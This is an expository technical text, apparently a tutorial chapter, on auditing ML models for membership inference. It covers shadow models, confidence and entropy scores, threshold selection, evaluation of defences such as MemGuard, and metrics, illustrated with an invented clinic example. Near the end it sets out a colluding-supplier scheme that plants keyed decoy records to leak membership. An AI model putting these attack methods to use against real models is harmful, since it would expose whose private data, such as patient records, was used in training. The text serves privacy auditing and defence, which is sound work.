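Shokri and colleagues expected more shadow models to make the attack more accurate, and used between 8 and 100. Salem and colleagues found no significant difference between one and ten. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Shokri and colleagues train a separate attack classifier for each class, while Salem and colleagues train a single classifier on all classes. With 100 classes and 10,000 training records, one shadow model provides about 100 members per class, which is very little for a separate classifier. Ten shadow models provide about 1,000. A single classifier learns from all classes, so one shadow model already gives it thousands of examples.

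The clinic's data has only two classes, and a single shadow model provides 3,000 members even for the rarer one, which is enough to train the classifier. A few more shadow models are still useful because training is partly random and a single run may be atypical. In a recent benchmark, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained five shadow models, each on a random 80% of the shadow data.

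The auditor needs many more shadow models to judge each record by how models behave with and without it, as in the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) reports that the strongest such attacks need hundreds of shadow models, and *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) describes the computation required as a serious obstacle for large models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) had 484 shadow models available, but attacks that used a single number per record stopped improving at 32, while those that used more information per record kept finding more members.

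Making each shadow model more informative can save computing power. The standard protocol trains shadow models without using the target model, so their outputs on a given record vary widely. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* proposes training them to mimic the target's behaviour.

### When the shadow models differ from the target

Early tests suggested that a shadow model needs to match the target model's settings only roughly. On shopping records, Salem and colleagues gave the shadow model half the target's batch size (the number of records the algorithm processes at a time), number of hidden units and regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting). The attack's precision and recall were 86% and 83%, compared with 89% and 86% when the settings matched exactly. Doubling the settings instead gave 82% and 80%.

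Using a shadow model of a different kind from the target was more damaging. For example, when the shadow model was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and the target was a neural network, the results were "not very promising". Salem and colleagues instead trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same shadow data and gave the attack classifier the outputs of all three. This matched the ordinary attack when the target was a neural network or a logistic regression, but against a random forest, precision fell from 100% to 94%.

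Attacks have lost much more of their power in recent tests. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, studied image models that developers adapt from a large pretrained network with only 50 or 100 pictures per class. They attacked these models with LiRA, mostly with 128 shadow models, and counted the members it caught while falsely flagging 0.1% of non-members. An attacker who doesn't know the target's hyperparameters, such as the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), would naturally choose those that make the shadow models most accurate. An attack that did this caught only a quarter as many members as one that used the target's own hyperparameters.

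The remedy was to choose the settings that make the shadow models' outputs most like the target's. The attacker runs the same shadow records through the target and through a candidate shadow model, and notes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the losses in each case. The mismatch between the two, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

½ [ (μ_S − μ_T)² / σ_S² + σ_T² / σ_S² − ln(σ_T² / σ_S²) − 1 ],

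where S stands for the shadow model and T for the target. It is zero when the means and the standard deviations agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target's losses have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.40. A setting that gives shadow losses with a mean of 0.20 and the same spread scores 0.28, and one with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.42 scores 0.01. The attacker picks the latter, even if the former gives a more accurate model.

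With settings chosen this way, the attack did about as well as with the true ones. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that keeping hyperparameters secret doesn't improve privacy. It does mean the attack needs more training runs. Sixteen candidate settings were enough, but finding each one takes 20 trial runs, so by their formula an attack with 128 shadow models needs 447 training runs in total.

Hiding the network's structure, or architecture, was more effective. When the shadow models used a different pretrained network from the target, the attack identified nearly 93% fewer members at the same false-positive rate. Matching the outputs still helped, but did not come close to making up the loss. A determined attacker might try several architectures, similar to Salem and colleagues' mixture of three model types.

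Other recent work also found that attacks get worse when the shadow models don't match the target. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) changed the shadow models' architecture, training algorithm and share of the training data, and every attack it tested did worse. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) trained shadow models on the part of CINIC-10 from CIFAR-10 and the target on the part from ImageNet, another picture collection. Although both parts show the same kinds of object, all the individual attacks did significantly worse than with matched data.

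Salem and colleagues measured precision and recall over all records, on models that overfitted heavily. The strongest attacks now use small differences in individual records, and Pradhan and colleagues score them at very low false-positive rates, where a slight mismatch between shadow and target can hide the few members that stand out. Both findings can therefore be right. Shadow models that only roughly imitate the target still reveal large leaks, but an auditor who wants to find the few exposed members has to copy the target's training closely.

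Copying the target's training procedure exactly can sometimes weaken the attack. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked image models trained with data augmentation, in which the developer randomly crops, mirrors or otherwise alters the pictures during training. When the target used one set of alterations, an attacker who used the same set for the shadow models did up to five times better than one who used none. But when the target combined all the alterations, copying them made the attack worse. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that so much randomness makes it impossible to reproduce the pictures the target was trained on. That model was also hard to attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 0.18% of its members, compared with 19.56% for a model trained without augmentation.

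An auditor who works for the clinic can avoid most of these problems by running the clinic's own training code on the shadow sets, with the same settings and stopping rule. Regulators or outside researchers without the code will probably understate the leakage, and should report which training details they guessed.

### How well the attack classifier holds up

Researchers still use the basic design. *TIER* (2026), a paper on protecting membership privacy, assumes an attacker who trains a shadow model and an attack classifier on data from the target's distribution. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) uses a similar attack to test whether a system protects models that run on users' devices. The attack's classifier receives the probabilities and a flag for whether the target's prediction was correct.

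As a measure of leakage, however, the attack classifier now looks weak. Chen and colleagues compared it with a simple cut-off on the model's confidence in the correct answer, on equal numbers of members and non-members. The table shows the share of correct guesses, next to the generalisation gap of each target in percentage points:

| Target model | Gap | Shokri and colleagues' attack | Salem and colleagues' attack | Cut-off on confidence |
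|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer network | 38 | 63.0% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 4-layer network | 16 | 51.2% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 11 | 54.1% | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| ImageNet pictures in 100 classes, 28-layer network | 4.5 | 50.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% |

The comparison favours the classifiers, because their tests allowed tuning on the target's true membership labels, whereas the cut-offs come from shadow models alone. An auditor who relied on either classifier would still have concluded that the 4-layer network leaked almost no membership information, although a simpler rule was correct 61% of the time.

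A result of 50% may therefore mean that the target does not leak or that the attack classifier learned nothing. A classifier that gives the same answer for every record also scores exactly 50%, which may have happened in some of these runs. To help distinguish these cases, the auditor can leave one shadow model out of the classifier's training data and attack it first. If the attack works on that shadow model but not on the target, the two models probably differ in a way that affects the attack. If it fails on both, the auditor should try a simpler rule before reporting that the target is safe.

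## Choosing a score and a threshold on shadow models

An auditor can guess membership without an attack classifier by computing a single number from the model's output, called the attack score, and declaring a record a member if its score passes a threshold. The shadow models are then used only to choose the threshold. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, argued that several published studies had underestimated leakage by relying on attack classifiers alone, and re-tested the same kinds of model with four simple scores.

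### Four attack scores

Suppose the clinic's model gives a patient a probability of 0.98 for "hospital stay" and 0.02 for "no hospital stay" (invented numbers). The table shows the four scores for this output, first if the patient had a stay, then if they did not. In the formulas, p_i is the probability the model gives class i, y is the true class, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Score | Formula | Typical of members | Patient had a stay | Patient had no stay |
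|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 1 if the most probable class is y, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | p_y | High | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i ln p_i, over all classes | Low | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Modified entropy | −(1 − p_y) ln p_y − Σ p_i ln(1 − p_i), the sum running over the wrong classes | Low | 0.0008 | 7.7 |

The crudest score is whether the model classifies a record correctly. The attacker declares every correctly classified record a member, which takes one query per record and needs no threshold or shadow model. The true-positive rate is then the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new data, so the attack's accuracy is 50% plus half the generalisation gap. One of Song and Mittal's models, which predicted the main procedure of Texas hospital patients, correctly classified 81.0% of its training records and 52.3%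 of new ones, and the attack on it was 64.4% accurate. Li and colleagues treat this attack's accuracy as a lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

Confidence also separates members from non-members among the correct predictions. Since the loss is −ln p_y, a threshold of 0.90 on confidence picks out the same records as a threshold of 0.105 on the loss. Ye and colleagues argue theoretically that comparing the loss with a constant is approximately the best possible test for a randomly chosen record and model. The approximation needs a large dataset and simplifying assumptions, so it explains why the method works well but doesn't guarantee that no other test works better.

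Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets an equal share. Members should have low entropy, because training pushes the model towards certainty on their records. But the formula doesn't use the true class, so the patient in the table scores 0.098 whichever class is correct. Entropy can therefore give the same score to a confident right answer, which suggests membership, and a confident wrong answer, which strongly suggests non-membership.

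Song and Mittal designed modified entropy to fix this. It falls as the model assigns more probability to the true class and rises as the model assigns more to any wrong class. It is zero when the model gives the true class a probability of 1 and infinite when it gives a wrong class a probability of 1. In their experiments, modified entropy beat plain entropy on every model.

Modified entropy has only a small advantage over confidence. With two classes the formula reduces to −2(1 − p_y) ln p_y, which depends only on the confidence, so for the clinic's model the two scores rank patients identically and lead to the same guesses. With more classes they can differ. If the true class gets 0.6 and a single wrong class gets the other 0.4, modified entropy is 0.41, but if two wrong classes get 0.2 each, it is 0.29. In Song and Mittal's tests the two scores usually came within half a percentage point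 of each other. The largest difference was 1.8 points in favour of modified entropy, on a model trained on the places people had visited.

### Finding the threshold

The clinic's auditor uses confidence as the score and sets the threshold like this:

1. Train a shadow model on the 10,000 shadow members.
2. Record its confidence in the true outcome for each of the 10,000 shadow members and 10,000 shadow non-members.
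3. For each possible threshold, work out the share of members and the share of non-members at or above it.
4. Calculate the attack accuracy, which is the average of the share of members above the threshold and the share of non-members below it, and keep the threshold with the highest value.
5. Freeze that threshold.
6. Run the target members and target non-members through the target model, apply the frozen threshold once, and count the right guesses.

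Step 3 normally covers every confidence value that occurs in the shadow data. Three invented ones are enough to show the calculation:

| Threshold | Shadow members declared members | Shadow non-members declared members | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 84% | 62% | (84 + 38) / 2 = 61% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 50% | (76 + 50) / 2 = 63% |
| 0.99 | 48% | 26% | (48 + 74) / 2 = 61% |

The auditor chooses a threshold of 0.90. Compared with 0.80, this threshold correctly flags 800 fewer members but wrongly flags 1,200 fewer non-members, which is a good trade. Raising it again to 0.99 would correctly flag 2,800 fewer members and wrongly flag only 2,400 fewer non-members.

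The 63% was measured on the shadow model, using the same records that determined the threshold, so it is not the result of the audit. The result is the target's figure, which may be higher or lower, and the auditor has to accept it. An auditor who is disappointed by that figure, tries a threshold of 0.95 on the target and reports the better of the two results is tuning the attack on the target's membership list.

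With several shadow models, the auditor can pool their scores to find one threshold or find a threshold for each model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) takes the median of the models' thresholds, so that one atypical shadow model has little influence.

Aiming for the highest accuracy makes sense only if a false alarm and a missed member are equally bad. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes attackers who choose a loss threshold for other goals, such as maximum precision or a fixed false-positive rate. To fix the false-positive rate, the auditor needs only the shadow non-members. If the clinic's attacker will tolerate false alarms on 26% of non-members, the threshold is 0.99, because 26% of shadow non-members reach it. Ye and colleagues set thresholds this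 way and criticise studies that try every threshold on the target without saying how an attacker would choose one in advance.

### A threshold for each class

The clinic's model is less confident about the rarer outcome, so a single threshold suits the two outcomes poorly, as a single attack classifier would. Carrying out steps 3 and 4 separately for each true class fixes this. The thresholds might then be 0.85 for patients who had a stay and 0.95 for those who did not (invented numbers).

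Song and Mittal measured the benefit of class-specific thresholds on the Texas hospital records. On an undefended model, these thresholds raised accuracy from 64.7% to 67.8% for the confidence attack and from 64.8% to 67.7% for the modified-entropy attack. On two other versions of the model, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points.

A model can leak more about some classes than others, and its confidence can also vary by class. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, set a separate confidence threshold for each of the ten classes of a CIFAR-10 image model. The attack guessed membership correctly about 90% of the time in the most exposed class and 64% in the least exposed. Neural attack classifiers gave almost the same two figures.

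Class-specific thresholds each rest on fewer records. Song and Mittal's models had on average 500 training records per class for CIFAR-100 images, 100 for the Texas hospital data and 33 for the location data. With as few as 33, the best threshold depends partly on chance. If the scores in a class carried no information about membership, the best threshold for 33 members and 33 non-members would still look about 57% accurate on those records, on average, because the auditor picks whichever cut-off happens to fit them best. The figure would be 54% with 100 of each and 52% with 500, but on the target all these thresholds would be right half the time.

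Good thresholds also matter most for small classes. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues found that attack precision was generally higher in classes with less training data. For small classes, an auditor can train more shadow models on different samples, which gives more scores per class, or use a common threshold for the smallest classes. Testing both options on a shadow model that was not used to set the thresholds will show which works better.

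### From a threshold to a probability

A threshold gives the same answer for a patient just above 0.90 and one at 0.999, although the evidence is much stronger for the second. Song and Mittal therefore proposed a privacy risk score, which estimates the probability that a record is a member given the model's output on it. If members and non-members are equally common beforehand, the estimate is

r = P(output | member) / [P(output | member) + P(output | non-member)],

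and the shadow models supply both probabilities. The clinic's invented figures give these estimates:

| Confidence | Share of shadow members | Share of shadow non-members | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 16% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 8% | 12% | 40% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 28% | 24% | 54% |
| 0.99 or more | 48% | 26% | 65% |

The risk score passes 50% at a confidence of 0.90, which is why that threshold gave the highest accuracy. Song and Mittal used modified entropy instead of confidence and made a separate estimate for each class.

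To test the method, they grouped the records of three shopping models by risk score and compared each group's average score with its true share of members. The typical error was between 0.05 and 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they treated the output of a neural attack classifier as a probability, the error was about 0.26, because training pushes the classifier's outputs towards 0 or 1 regardless of how strong the evidence is.

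On the Texas data, classes with larger generalisation gaps had higher average risk scores, with a correlation of 0.94. But like an attack classifier, the risk score applies the same rule to every patient in a class, however easy each is to predict. Fixing this requires a separate threshold for each record and many more shadow models.

### Tuning on the target's own labels

The auditor knows which records the target was trained on, so they could skip the shadow models and choose the threshold that best separates the target's own members from its non-members. Song, Shokri and Mittal did this in their 2019 study to measure the worst case, and noted that a real adversary could learn the threshold from shadow models instead.

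Tuning the threshold on the target overstates what an outside attacker could achieve, because the threshold then fits that model's particular level of confidence, which shadow models only approximate. If the clinic's target were a little more confident than its shadow models about everybody, the best threshold might be 0.94, but an outsider would still use 0.90. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found in 2026 that shadow-tuned thresholds can miss their intended false-positive rate badly on models that generalise well.

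A threshold tuned on the target also fits random variation in the records being tested, which inflates the attack's measured accuracy. If the model leaks nothing, a single threshold tuned on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members adds less than half a percentage point. Class-specific thresholds tuned on 33 members and 33 non-members per class add about seven points, so the auditor would report about 57% instead of 50%. Tuning on half of the target's records and testing on the other half removes this error, but the auditor still uses information that an outsider lacks.

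A target-tuned figure can still be useful. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know how well an attacker could do with the best possible threshold, because an attacker may have better shadow models than the auditor or may already know some of the members. Chen and colleagues distinguish "audit mode", in which the auditor tunes on true membership labels to measure worst-case leakage, from "attack mode", in which only shadow data is available. An auditor may report the audit-mode figure as an upper bound if they state how they chose the threshold and the test is large enough that chance has little effect on the result.

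The bound covers only thresholds on the score being tested. Another score might reveal more about membership, so 52% attack accuracy from an entropy threshold tuned on the target model would not show that confidence also reveals little.

It is best to report results at both the shadow-tuned and the target-tuned threshold. If even the target-tuned threshold does no better than chance, the score does not separate members from non-members on this model, and better shadow models will not help. If the target-tuned threshold does well and the shadow-tuned one does not, the target leaks membership information and the shadow models imitate it poorly. The auditor should then look for differences between how the target and the shadow models were trained before concluding that the model is safe.

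### Two defences under a second test

Song and Mittal mainly targeted two defences whose inventors had reported attack accuracies close to 50%, measured with neural attack classifiers.

Nasr and colleagues developed adversarial regularisation, which builds an attack into training. In each round, an attack classifier learns to distinguish the model's outputs on training records from its outputs on a reference set of other records. Training then updates the model to predict well while making the classifier fail. This lowers accuracy somewhat, so Song and Mittal compared it with early stopping, which ends ordinary training before the model has memorised as much. They saved the undefended model after each pass through the data and picked versions about as accurate as the defended model.

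| Data and training | Accuracy on new records | Attack classifier | Best simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, no defence | 80.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Shopping, adversarial regularisation | 76.6% | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Shopping, early stopping | 76.4% | Not tested | 59.2% |
| Texas hospitals, no defence | 52.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| Texas hospitals, adversarial regularisation | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% |
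| Texas hospitals, early stopping | 47.9% | Not tested | 59.5% |

The defence reduces leakage, but early stopping reduces it about as much and needs no special method. On the hospital data, the attack did 0.9 points worse against the defended model than against the early-stopped one, but the defended model was 1.5 points less accurate.

The defence even seems to have put a few people at greater risk. No member of the undefended shopping model's training set had a risk score of 0.8 or more. Under adversarial regularisation, an attacker who flagged only records scoring at least 0.9 would have found 0.2% of the members, or around 40 shoppers, with 83.3% precision.

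Jia and colleagues' MemGuard leaves the model alone and alters its answers. Before returning the probabilities, it adds the smallest noise that makes the developer's own attack classifier output exactly 0.5, "don't know". The noise may never change which class comes out on top, so the model stays as accurate as before. The table shows attack accuracy with and without it:

| Data and defence | Best attack classifier | Correct prediction | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy |
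|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations, none | 81.1% | 68.7% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Locations, MemGuard | 50.1% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 52.1% | 68.8% |
| Texas hospitals, none | 74.0% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 66.6% | 79.4% |
| Texas hospitals, MemGuard | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.1% | 54.6% | 74.0% |

On the hospital data, attack accuracy rose from the reported 50.3% to 74.2% with the crudest score, which checks only whether the model's top answer is right. The model was right about 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of new ones. MemGuard never changes the top answer, so it cannot affect this attack. Under any defence that preserves every prediction, the generalisation gap sets a minimum for the attack's accuracy. MemGuard cut the best attack's accuracy by about 5 points on the hospital data and 12 on the location data, but nearly all of the attack's remaining advantage over guessing came from the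 generalisation gap.

Jia and colleagues had tried six attack classifiers against MemGuard. Four did not account for the defence. The fifth rounded the probabilities to one decimal place to remove the noise, which failed when the noise was large. The sixth used a training method meant to make a classifier insensitive to small changes, but such classifiers often do badly on new records. In both of these cases, the imagined attacker did not know how MemGuard computes its noise.

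Nasr and colleagues had reported that white-box attacks, which can inspect a model's parameters, had a clear advantage over their own black-box classifier. Against the best simple score, the advantage was only 0.5 points on the Texas data and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, but 6.3 on the shopping data.

### Training the shadow models with the target's defence

Song and Mittal concluded that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows the defence, trains shadow models with it, and sets the thresholds on those models.

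Suppose the clinic softens its model's probabilities with temperature scaling, but the auditor does not soften the shadow models' outputs. For two classes, temperature scaling takes a root of the odds. At a temperature of 4, odds of 9 to 1 become 1.73 to 1, so a confidence of 0.90 falls to 0.63, and 0.99 falls to 0.76. The auditor would still use the threshold of 0.90. Only patients whose original confidence was above 0.9998 would pass it, and the measured accuracy would be close to 50%. If the auditor softened the shadow models' outputs too, the procedure would select a threshold of 0.63, and the accuracy on the shadow data would again be 63%, because softening does not change the order of the patients by confidence. With more than two classes the order can change, and Song, Shokri and Mittal found that higher temperatures weakened their attacks on two image datasets.

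The auditor applies the clinic's defence to every shadow model, using only shadow data. A training-time defence, such as adversarial regularisation, has to run while the shadow models train, with its own reference records. Those records influence the model, so the auditor should not also use them as non-members. A defence that alters outputs, such as MemGuard, has to alter the shadow models' outputs before the auditor calculates any scores.

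The score may also need to change. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested a defence called HAMP that replaces a model's probabilities with random ones in the same order. They trained 64 image models with the defence and attacked each in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a strong attack based on confidence found 2.1% of the members. They then ignored the probabilities and recorded which of 18 shifted and mirrored versions of each picture the model classified correctly, and trained a simple classifier on the shadow models' results. This attack found almost three times as many members. They do not claim it is the best possible attack, so the true leakage may be greater.

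Defences against other threats can also call for a new score. Song, Shokri and Mittal found that models leaked more when trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to make mistakes. On a set of face photographs, a confidence attack guessed membership correctly 55.9% of the time against an ordinary model and 61.7% against one hardened in this way. Measuring confidence on slightly altered photographs raised accuracy against the hardened model to 68.8%, because that model resisted the changes better on its training pictures than on new ones. These attacks were tuned on the target models, so an outsider might do somewhat worse. But the attacker did not need to know the exact size of the changes used in training, since similar sizes worked about as well.

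Recent work on tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a language model, follows the same pattern. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests a defence that removes the most revealing pieces from the vocabulary. It measures attacks by AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The defence cut the AUC to 0.548 for an attacker unaware of it, but an attacker who adapted the statistic to the defence reached 0.694.

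Song and Mittal recommend comparing any defence that lowers a model's accuracy with early stopping at the same accuracy. Aerni and colleagues add a tougher baseline, DP-SGD, the usual way of training with differential privacy, which adds noise at each step. They used so little noise that the formal guarantee was worthless, and the model was at least 88% accurate on CIFAR-10. Even so, HAMP, the best of the five other defences they studied, leaked ten times as much at slightly lower accuracy. They measured leakage on unusual records that they had planted to stand in for the most exposed people.

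## Attack accuracy and membership advantage

The clinic's auditor now has a frozen rule, which declares a patient a member if the model's confidence in the true outcome is at least 0.90. The auditor applies it once to the target model's members and non-members and gets these invented counts:

| | Declared member | Declared non-member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target members | 7,400 | 2,600 | 10,000 |
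| Target non-members | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Attack accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, here (7,400 + 5,000) out of 20,000, or 62%. Membership advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 74% minus 50%, or 24 percentage points. The same threshold gave 63% accuracy on the shadow model, so accuracy fell by only about one percentage point when the auditor applied it to the target.

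On a balanced test the two figures contain the same information. Half of the records are members, and the attack is right about a share TPR of them. The other half are non-members, and it is right about a share 1 − FPR of those. So

accuracy = ½ TPR + ½ (1 − FPR) = ½ + ½ (TPR − FPR),

and doubling both sides and subtracting one gives

2 × accuracy − 1 = TPR − FPR = advantage.

Yeom and colleagues defined advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess minus one, and noted that it equals the difference between the two rates. Li and colleagues define it as accuracy minus one half, so they would give the clinic's attack 12 points. Anyone comparing advantages from two papers should check which definition each uses.

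### Accuracy on unequal numbers

If members make up a share q of the test records, the formula for accuracy becomes q × TPR + (1 − q) × (1 − FPR), which depends on q as well as on the model. The table applies the clinic's rates of 74% and 50% to three test sets:

| Members tested | Non-members tested | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 62% | 50% | 24 points |
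| 10,000 | 30,000 | 56% | 75% | 24 points |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 71% | 87.5% | 24 points |

The attack and the leak are the same in every row, but judged by accuracy alone, the attack would look weak in the second row and strong in the third. In both of those rows, an attacker who ignored the model would have been right more often.

*Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) derives the most accurate attack for someone who knows only q and the model's accuracy on training and new records. When members are rare enough, that attack is to answer "non-member" every time. If the clinic's model is right about 99% of its training records and 81% of new ones, and a quarter of the test records are members, then correctly predicted members make up about 25% of the records tested and correctly predicted non-members about 61%. Even a correctly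 predicted record is therefore more likely to be a non-member. Always answering "non-member" would be 75% accurate, so that accuracy would be no evidence of a leak.

An auditor with different numbers of members and non-members can report the advantage or the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the attack classifies correctly. Chen and colleagues use balanced accuracy in their benchmark. It equals the attack's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, which is 62% for the clinic in every row of the table.

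### Sampling error and retraining

Another random sample of patients would have given slightly different counts. With n₁ members and n₀ non-members, the standard error of the advantage is

√[ TPR (1 − TPR) / n₁ + FPR (1 − FPR) / n₀ ].

For the clinic this is √(0.1924/10,000 + 0.25/10,000), or 0.67 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.3 points, so the 95% interval for the advantage is 22.7 to 25.3 points. Accuracy changes half as much as advantage, so its margin is about 0.65 points. With only 100 members and 100 non-members, the margin on the advantage would be 13 points, and the auditor could conclude little more than that the model leaks some membership information.

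The formula assumes that the auditor fixed the threshold beforehand. Choosing the threshold on the same records pushes the result upwards, and the margin does not account for that. The formula also treats the members as a sample, but the clinic's auditor tested every record the target trained on. For this one model, the 74% is therefore exact and only the 50% is uncertain, which would narrow the margin to 1.0 point.

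Neither margin covers the variation between training runs. Training starts from random parameters and processes the records in random order, so if the clinic trained again on the same 10,000 patients, it would get a somewhat different model, which might leak more or less. Testing more patients does not measure this variation, because every test queries the same model.

Retraining a model with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) can change an attack's AUC by much more than the sampling error. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) adapted a small language model to clinical notes three times, changing only the seed, and measured the AUC of five attacks. They estimated the sampling error by recalculating each AUC on 1,000 random resamples of the test records, which gave standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.003. Every attack's AUC was 0.056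 to 0.072 lower in the two reruns than in the original run, more than twenty times the standard deviation. The two reruns gave almost identical results, and the five attacks ranked in the same order in all three runs.

Attack results for individual members vary too. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), the chance that an attack flagged a given member differed considerably across models trained on different random splits of 16.8 million texts. Jebreel and Sánchez found that repeating LiRA with a new seed also changes which members it flags.

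If the clinic is about to release this particular model, the sampling margin is the right one to report. If it retrains every few months, or wants to know whether a defence works, the auditor should train several target models and report how much the advantage varies between them. Suppose a defence appeared to cut the advantage from 24 points to 20. The sampling margin on that difference is under 2 points, so the improvement would look real, but a new seed alone might have produced it.

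### The generalisation gap as an attack

An attacker can turn overfitting directly into membership advantage, as Yeom and colleagues proved. Their attack works with any loss that has a known maximum B:

1. Query the model on the record and compute the loss.
2. Answer "non-member" with probability loss/B, and "member" otherwise.

The proof takes three lines. Averaged over the training records, the attacker answers "member" with probability 1 − (mean training loss)/B, which is the true-positive rate. Averaged over new records, the attacker answers "member" with probability 1 − (mean loss on new records)/B, which is the false-positive rate. Subtracting one from the other gives

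advantage = (mean loss on new records − mean training loss) / B.

The numerator is the generalisation gap, measured in loss. The original theorem uses the average gap over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, but the same proof works for a single model's gap.

The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so B is 1. The attacker then doesn't need to randomise and answers "member" exactly when the model's prediction is correct. This is the correct-prediction score from the previous section, and its advantage is the model's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones. For the clinic's model, the advantage is 99% minus 81%, or 18 points, which gives an attack accuracy of 59%.

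When the loss can take many values, as with one minus the confidence in the true outcome, the attack amounts to comparing the loss with a threshold drawn at random between 0 and B. Its advantage is the average of the advantages at those thresholds, so at least one fixed threshold does at least as well. The best threshold's advantage is therefore at least the gap divided by B.

The usual logarithmic loss has no maximum, so the theorem does not cover it directly. To attack image networks, Yeom and colleagues compared each record's loss with the average training loss, which developers often publish. This attack needs one query per record and no shadow models. It identified over 99% of members, with a precision of 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. The shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues had reached a precision of 72–74% on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on CIFAR-100.

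*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) calls the correct-prediction rule the "gap attack" and uses it as a baseline, counting only what an attack achieves beyond it as extra information. The clinic's threshold attack has an advantage of 24 points and the baseline has 18, so the threshold attack adds 6 points.

Those 6 points come from patients whom the model predicts correctly with a confidence below 0.90, the only patients on whom the two attacks disagree. With two possible outcomes, a confidence of at least 0.90 in the true one means that the prediction is right, so the baseline also flags every patient the threshold attack flags. There are 2,500 patients on whom the attacks disagree among the members (99% minus 74%) and 3,100 among the non-members (81% minus 50%). The threshold attack calls them all non-members, so it gets 2,500 more members wrong than the baseline and 3,100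 more non-members right. The sampling margin on the 6 points is about 1.2, so the improvement is real for this model.

Many confidence attacks improve on the baseline by even less. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) looks at correctly and wrongly classified records separately and finds that members and non-members get similar confidence within each group. The attacks mostly exploit the model's higher error rate on non-members. An auditor should report the baseline next to any other result, because it needs only two accuracy figures and shows how much of a leak comes from plain overfitting.

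### Leakage without a gap

A gap is sufficient for a leak but not necessary. To prove this, Yeom and colleagues imagined that the supplier of the training software colludes with the attacker. If the clinic bought such software, the scheme would work like this:

1. The supplier and the attacker agree on a few secret keys.
2. For each patient in the training set, the software uses each key to scramble the patient's data into a decoy record and to assign the decoy an outcome. The result looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
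3. The software adds the decoys to the training set and trains as usual.
4. The attacker, who holds a patient's record, computes that patient's decoys and queries the model on them.
5. If the model returns the assigned outcome for every decoy, the attacker declares the patient a member.

The model was not trained on a non-member's decoys, so with two possible outcomes, its prediction for each decoy matches the assigned outcome about half the time by chance. With ten keys, all ten predictions would match for about one non-member in a thousand. The decoys don't resemble real patients, so learning them hardly changes the model's predictions for real people or its generalisation gap. In the formal proof, the advantage approaches its maximum as the number of keys grows.

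Yeom and colleagues tested the scheme with three keys on image networks. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on handwritten digits, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The larger networks had a gap between training and test accuracy of less than 2 points on the digits and at least 80 on CIFAR-100, yet the attacker's advantage was at least 90 points on both. An auditor who queried such a model only with real patients' records would miss the planted leak.

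The accuracy gap also ignores confidence, so an honestly trained model that predicts correctly for everyone can still be more confident about its members. Because the gap is an average, a gap of one percentage point could mean that the clinic's model predicts correctly for 100 of its 10,000 members only because it memorised them.

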